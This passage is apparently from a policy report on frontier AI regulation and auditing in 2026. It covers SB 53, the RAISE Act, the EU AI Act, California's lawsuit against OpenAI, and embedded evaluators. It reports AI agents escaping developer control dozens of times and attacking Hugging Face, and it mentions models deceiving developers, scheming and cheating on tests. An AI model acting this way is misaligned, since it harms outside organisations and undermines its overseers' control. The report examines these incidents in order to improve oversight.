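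That limit matters for incidents like OpenAI's in July 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also qualifies, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these definitions.

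### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version drops the prohibition and closely follows California's text, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

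The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign the code, and developers that don't sign must show that they comply by other means.

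| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Report due at release | Public summary of risk assessments and their results | Much the same as California's | Full report to the Commission's AI Office, under the code |
| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
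| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the code, a developer must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it places a model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time of release, but can accept it a little later if the developer supplies an interim report. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

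Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can also ask a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses these requests or supplies misleading information. These powers apply mostly after a release, but a developer that expects the Commission to repeat its tests has a reason to run them carefully beforehand.

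### Disclosure instead of exclusion

None of the three laws bars developers from using unverified evidence in a release decision. In California, a large developer must state in its transparency report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none can comply by saying so, unless it promised more in its own framework. The law's findings describe its purpose as creating more transparency and leave safety partly to developers "taking due care".

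The EU code comes closer. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must normally involve independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer still makes the final judgement, using both the evaluators' results and its own. It may give its own unverified results as much weight as it likes, but must explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

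SB 53 could still make a rule against relying on unchecked results enforceable if a developer put one in its framework. Releasing a model based on such results would then be a violation. But a developer that omits the rule can make the same release without risking a fine, so developers have a reason to leave it out.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money gains from breaking a rule when

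*G* > *p* × *F* + *R*,

where *G* is the gain from releasing earlier, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *R* is the cost of lost reputation. The chance of a penalty is usually low because somebody has to discover the breach, the authorities have to decide to act, and they have to win.

In August 2026, press reports put OpenAI's revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. At $40 billion, a company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, about every 13 minutes. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum. However, the reported figure is an unaudited run rate, which projects recent revenue over a whole year. The EU calculates its limit from turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company.

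Suppose that a new model would raise such a company's revenue by 3%. Releasing it a month early would bring in an extra $100 million, and perhaps $50 million after costs. Ignoring reputation for the moment, the fines compare as follows:

| Penalty | Size | Chance of a penalty above which the breach stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None, because even a certain fine leaves a gain of $49 million |
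| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | 50% |
| EU maximum | $1.2 billion | About 4.2% |

California's original maximum of $10 million would not have changed the first result. How a court counts violations matters more, and SB 53 does not specify whether a missing safeguard is one violation or a new one every day. The EU's figure is also a maximum, which regulators rarely impose for a first offence.

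If the company also expected to lose $20 million in business from damage to its reputation, a 2.5% chance of the EU fine would deter it. A single California fine would deter it only if the reputational loss were at least $49 million. A fine may help cause such a loss, because an official finding is more damaging than an accusation from a campaign group.

Withdrawing a model can be a stronger deterrent than a fine. If a regulator took a model off the market for as many days as it had been released early, the developer would lose roughly what it had gained from the early release. Customers might also switch to a competitor in the meantime.

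The calculation leaves out executives who obey the law because it is the law, and lawyers who advise them not to take the risk. It also assumes the gain is known. Even $1.2 billion may not deter a company that thinks a month's lead could decide which developer dominates the industry.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over these cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

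The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, even though the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which SB 53 penalises if those policies are part of a published framework. The Attorney General instead uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

The older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for fines, while California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The state can also show that the tests endangered others without having to win an argument about the wording of OpenAI's framework. Because unfair competition includes "unlawful" practices, the state could in principle still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim. If it wins without relying on SB 53, the judgment will not settle what that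 law requires.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 such incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the fines.

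The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI and, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), is higher than the company had disclosed publicly. It counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks on other organisations. California says it knows little more than the number, and complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even a regulator with legal powers can therefore struggle, as an outside reviewer can, to get evidence the company holds. In a lawsuit, however, the state can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand it over.

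OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to do so.

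Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but it isn't evidence against the charge that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring. According to NPR, the company admitted after the July attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

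California also had financial reasons to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI after a widely reported attack. It is less certain that the state would act over a late report that harmed nobody, which is a more likely kind of SB 53 breach.

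### Other investigations and the restriction on Fable 5

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, went further than the state by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems they have no reliable way to control, and cites their own warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence. Private plaintiffs cannot sue for fines under SB 53, and under the Unfair Competition Law they must show that they lost money or property. That could be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future disaster.

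*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that a coalition of state attorneys general made a request of OpenAI before any judgment. They asked it to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could demonstrate that such tests were safe. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does, but the attorneys general cannot enforce it through a letter.

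An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which may include breaking a voluntary promise to customers. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks that order.

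The European Commission has also sent requests for information, the mildest of its new powers. The answers can show whether a developer's records support its report to the AI Office, and the Commission can fine a developer for a false answer. A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a violation.

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US government restriction took it offline. SB 53 does not give any official the power to do this. The episode is evidence that a government can change which models are available much faster than a court case can, but here the government intervened directly rather than enforcing a company's safety framework.

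### Flexible law or minimum standards

SB 53 is a modest law partly because a stricter one failed. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He objected that it applied to models because of their size, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

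Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticized SB 1047 but credited the drafters of its successor, SB 53, with restraint and respect for technical reality. Flexible laws like SB 53 let developers change their tests as they learn more. A law passed in 2023 might have copied Anthropic's first threshold for models that can replicate themselves. A year later, the company decided that this threshold did not justify its strictest safeguards, but legislators would have needed months or years to correct the law.

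From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of who is covered. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definition. Changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

Critics of this approach, such as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, point out that the companies choose the rules they have to follow. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until outsiders have checked the evidence, and another promises to consult outsiders "where appropriate". If both release a model without any outside check, only the first risks a fine. Anthropic gave California a thinner document than its voluntary policy, as one would expect under such a law, although the company gave other reasons.

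A minimum standard would remove this disadvantage by giving both developers the same duty, such as having their evidence checked independently, whichever tests they chose. Such a law would be only as good as the available checkers, and a developer might do no more than the minimum. On balance, the experience with SB 53 favours flexible rules about what to test and a fixed rule about who checks the results, because when companies could choose how firm their promises were, even those that supported regulation left themselves room to interpret them.

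### Attempts at federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remained in force.

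Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers release the same model nationwide and should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. California accepted a version of this argument when it barred its cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Opponents of the moratorium objected that Congress offered no safety rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom presenting his state's law as a blueprint for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

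A comprehensive AI bill was before Congress by November 2026. It had not passed despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). Reuters mentions a proposal to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The agreement the White House negotiated with major AI companies is not binding.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least equivalent. This second provision suggests a way to set one national standard without weakening the existing rules. If Congress instead adopted weaker duties and completely overrode state law, California could no longer fine developers for breaking their own frameworks.

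## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

A law requiring developers to have their safety evidence checked would work only if there were enough competent, independent people to check it. Government institutes, nonprofits such as METR, accounting firms and consultancies could all do part of the work, and a company's own employees can reveal problems that outside auditors would not find. But "independent audit" can mean any of four different jobs, and a developer that has arranged one may still lack the other three.

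### Four jobs for an outsider

The most common job for an outside team is to run its own tests on the model and report how it behaved. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found no evidence in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of scheming (secretly working against its developer) than the models Apollo compared it with. This finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own test results were right.

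Outside testers can also find problems the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team at first thought that attackers could not use the flaws, and would have wrongly reported this if it had not analyzed them further.

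An outsider can instead check the developer's own tests by reading the raw records, repeating a sample of the tests and finding out how many versions of each one the developer ran. This is the most direct way to verify the developer's evidence. In the invented example of the developer that could run three tests and report any pass, the outsider would learn whether the model had passed all three or only one.

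A third job is to check whether the developer followed its safety framework, which can require very little technical work. Anyone who compared xAI's limit on lying with Grok Code Fast 1's score could have asked why the company was releasing the model. The last job is to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, since a company can comply fully with a bad one.

Few organisations are equipped for all of this. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, rated possible reviewers and noted that groups like METR and Apollo know a lot about advanced AI but had never conducted a compliance review. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance reviews and confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of organisation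 could work together, although each might then blame the other for a missed problem.

### Compliance reviews, from minimal to comprehensive

By May 2025 two developers, Anthropic and G42, had promised to commission reviews of whether they followed their frameworks. Such a promise can mean many things. Homewood and colleagues describe three versions:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
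|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is meant to work, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents, internal reports and staff interviews | Also everyday messages, monitoring systems, test results and the reviewer's own tests |
| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
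| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review probably wouldn't change a release. Its evidence can include signed statements from managers that they did what they were supposed to do. A reviewer who sees only such documents can't tell whether the staff did what the documents say.

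The controls in the stricter versions turn a vague promise into something a reviewer can check. If a company has promised to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release, the reviewer could check whether two employees are responsible for monitoring it, whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether the team meets after each release. Homewood and colleagues would have the reviewer test a random sample of such controls. But a company could pass every check and still have an inaccurate safety case, because two people can monitor a document without noticing its errors.

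Even a comprehensive review every 12 months would come too late for many releases. It could expose a breach and make the next one less likely, but it could stop a particular model only if it took place before launch. Homewood and colleagues also discuss event-triggered reviews, which would fit a release gate better.

### How much an auditor can rule out

Readers of an audit report also need to know how easily the company could have fooled the auditor. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and its work on preparing for advanced AI, launched a research institute called AVERI in January 2026 to develop this kind of auditing (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). That month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels".

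At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. AAL-1, the first level, matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, the auditor has more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor makes still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions.

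An auditor might need to see the inner workings of models, the training process, how the company divides its computing power and records of decisions, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. They recommend AAL-1 for developers of advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They do not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet, so for now even a very good audit cannot rule out that the company hid something important.

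They also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. This would have helped in the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, where Google first relied on tests of an older model to defend a much more capable update. If the earlier finding had been valid only up to a stated level of performance, the update would have needed a new finding.

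### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on whether outside audits can be trusted comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual report by a private auditor. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

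Their study covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement for two years and left the rest under the old one. Plants in the first group had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.

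In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Plants under the old arrangement reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would usually have cost. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements.

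Towards the end of the study, the researchers had the colleges take readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' figures. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

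The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard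 deviations.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not determine how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The repeat visits could also have been a strong deterrent. If each false reading had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented ten readings would have an 89% chance of at least one repeat visit.

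Doing the same for AI would be harder. A second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney, but METR's result from a single set of test runs ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the study, it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

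In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These "embedded evaluators" would have about the same access as employees. They could watch a model's training and talk to the people doing it, instead of testing a finished product for a few weeks.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would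 use their own money.

The companies soon clashed with evaluators over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. They worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors.

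Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators with whom it had already worked controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. That right could cover reports by Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, if Faculty counts as new. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

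On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares their terms with Altman's promise:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models have covertly worked against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
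| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months on the work, and Transluce's first assessment will take six weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more access than outside testers usually get, but less than employees have. thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people.

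None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own framework, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Transluce comes closest to verifying the evidence behind a release, since it will examine OpenAI's own tests. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would also cover how the test results affect release decisions.

It is not clear whether any embedded evaluator had started by early December. The start date of Apollo's project was still unknown in mid-November, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. In October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

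These arrangements have almost none of the features that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. The developers choose the evaluators, Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and neither company has announced random repeat checks or a reward for accuracy. A nonprofit that funds its own work is less dependent on the developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to return.

Outsiders had already done some substantial reviews without being embedded. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement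 lets readers judge how much the developer's control over publication matters. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but only after the harm had happened.

### The White House accord and audit laws

On 29 September 2026 executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Because the pledge allows either, a full review of whether a company followed its framework would satisfy it, but so might a much narrower assessment.

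OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. thezvi suspects OpenAI cited the accord because its clause is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise of employee-level access. Altman made that promise 17 days before the accord, so the agreements are weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, so developers will no longer be able to avoid an unwelcome audit by not hiring an auditor. But if they can still choose and pay their auditors, they can look for lenient ones, as the plants in Gujarat did.

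Two California bills concern auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding body. AB 1405, as drafted the same year, required AI auditors to register with a state agency and created a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register can help the state notice auditors who draw repeated complaints, though it doesn't ensure that auditors are competent.

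Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

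### Employees who report breaches

Employees may know about a skipped test or a changed result months before an auditor arrives. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. A large developer that does not follow its published framework breaks the law, so employees can report that too. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

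The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not mention outside evaluators.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

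Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company needs rules against leaking secrets. But evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. An OpenAI employee could point Apollo towards a problem, but Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

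Employees also have reasons to stay silent that no law removes. Homewood and colleagues mention high pay, fear of retaliation and the belief that nothing will change. They also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward. Employees who own company shares could be in that position before a big launch.

It is hard to find a case where an employee stopped a release by reporting that the company had broken its safety framework. The closest is probably GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled after researchers raised concerns during testing. But those researchers were doing their assigned work and did not accuse the company of breaking a rule. Anthropic responded to missing its own testing deadline by loosening it, and Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft's tests in India came about two years too late to stop them.

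### Objections to outside auditing

The experiment in Gujarat supports the objection that auditors serve the clients who pay them, but it also suggests a remedy, because the same firms reported honestly much more often when their incentives changed. Such changes are hard to get adopted. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors also have a reputation to protect, but in Gujarat this had not been enough to keep their reporting honest.

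A more technical objection is that auditors have no good standards to apply. If a framework allows a company to consult experts where appropriate, a reviewer can hardly find the company in breach. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies replace such clauses with specific conditions, and that reviewers say openly when they can't tell whether a company complied. That would at least show which promises have no content. Better wording won't make the evaluations themselves more accurate, though. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that they are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

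Qualified people are also scarce. CNBC describes the leading evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and a computer scientist it interviewed doubted that anyone had found a way to pay for enough evaluators. The companies could make the shortage worse with one measure they discussed with evaluators to protect trade secrets, which would stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Accounting firms could supply people for compliance reviews more quickly than for tests of models, which is a reason to keep the two jobs separate.

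The worry about secrets is legitimate. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider at a cloud provider discovered a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access a bank's data. Companies can reduce the risk by letting reviewers read sensitive documents only on site and recording which files they open. Banks and defence contractors already let auditors in under such conditions.

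In some tests, the developer and the evaluator can each keep confidential information from the other. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts also prevents a developer from training its model on them. This arrangement does not help with a compliance review, because the reviewer has to see how the company made its decision.

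The remaining objection is delay, which is strongest when reviewers start only after the company has finished its own tests. An embedded evaluator who had followed a model since training could report soon after the company's testers, though months of working with them might also make the evaluator more lenient. The published terms of OpenAI's agreements deal mainly with access and publication. Unless OpenAI also agrees to wait for the findings, it can release a model while Apollo is still writing its report.
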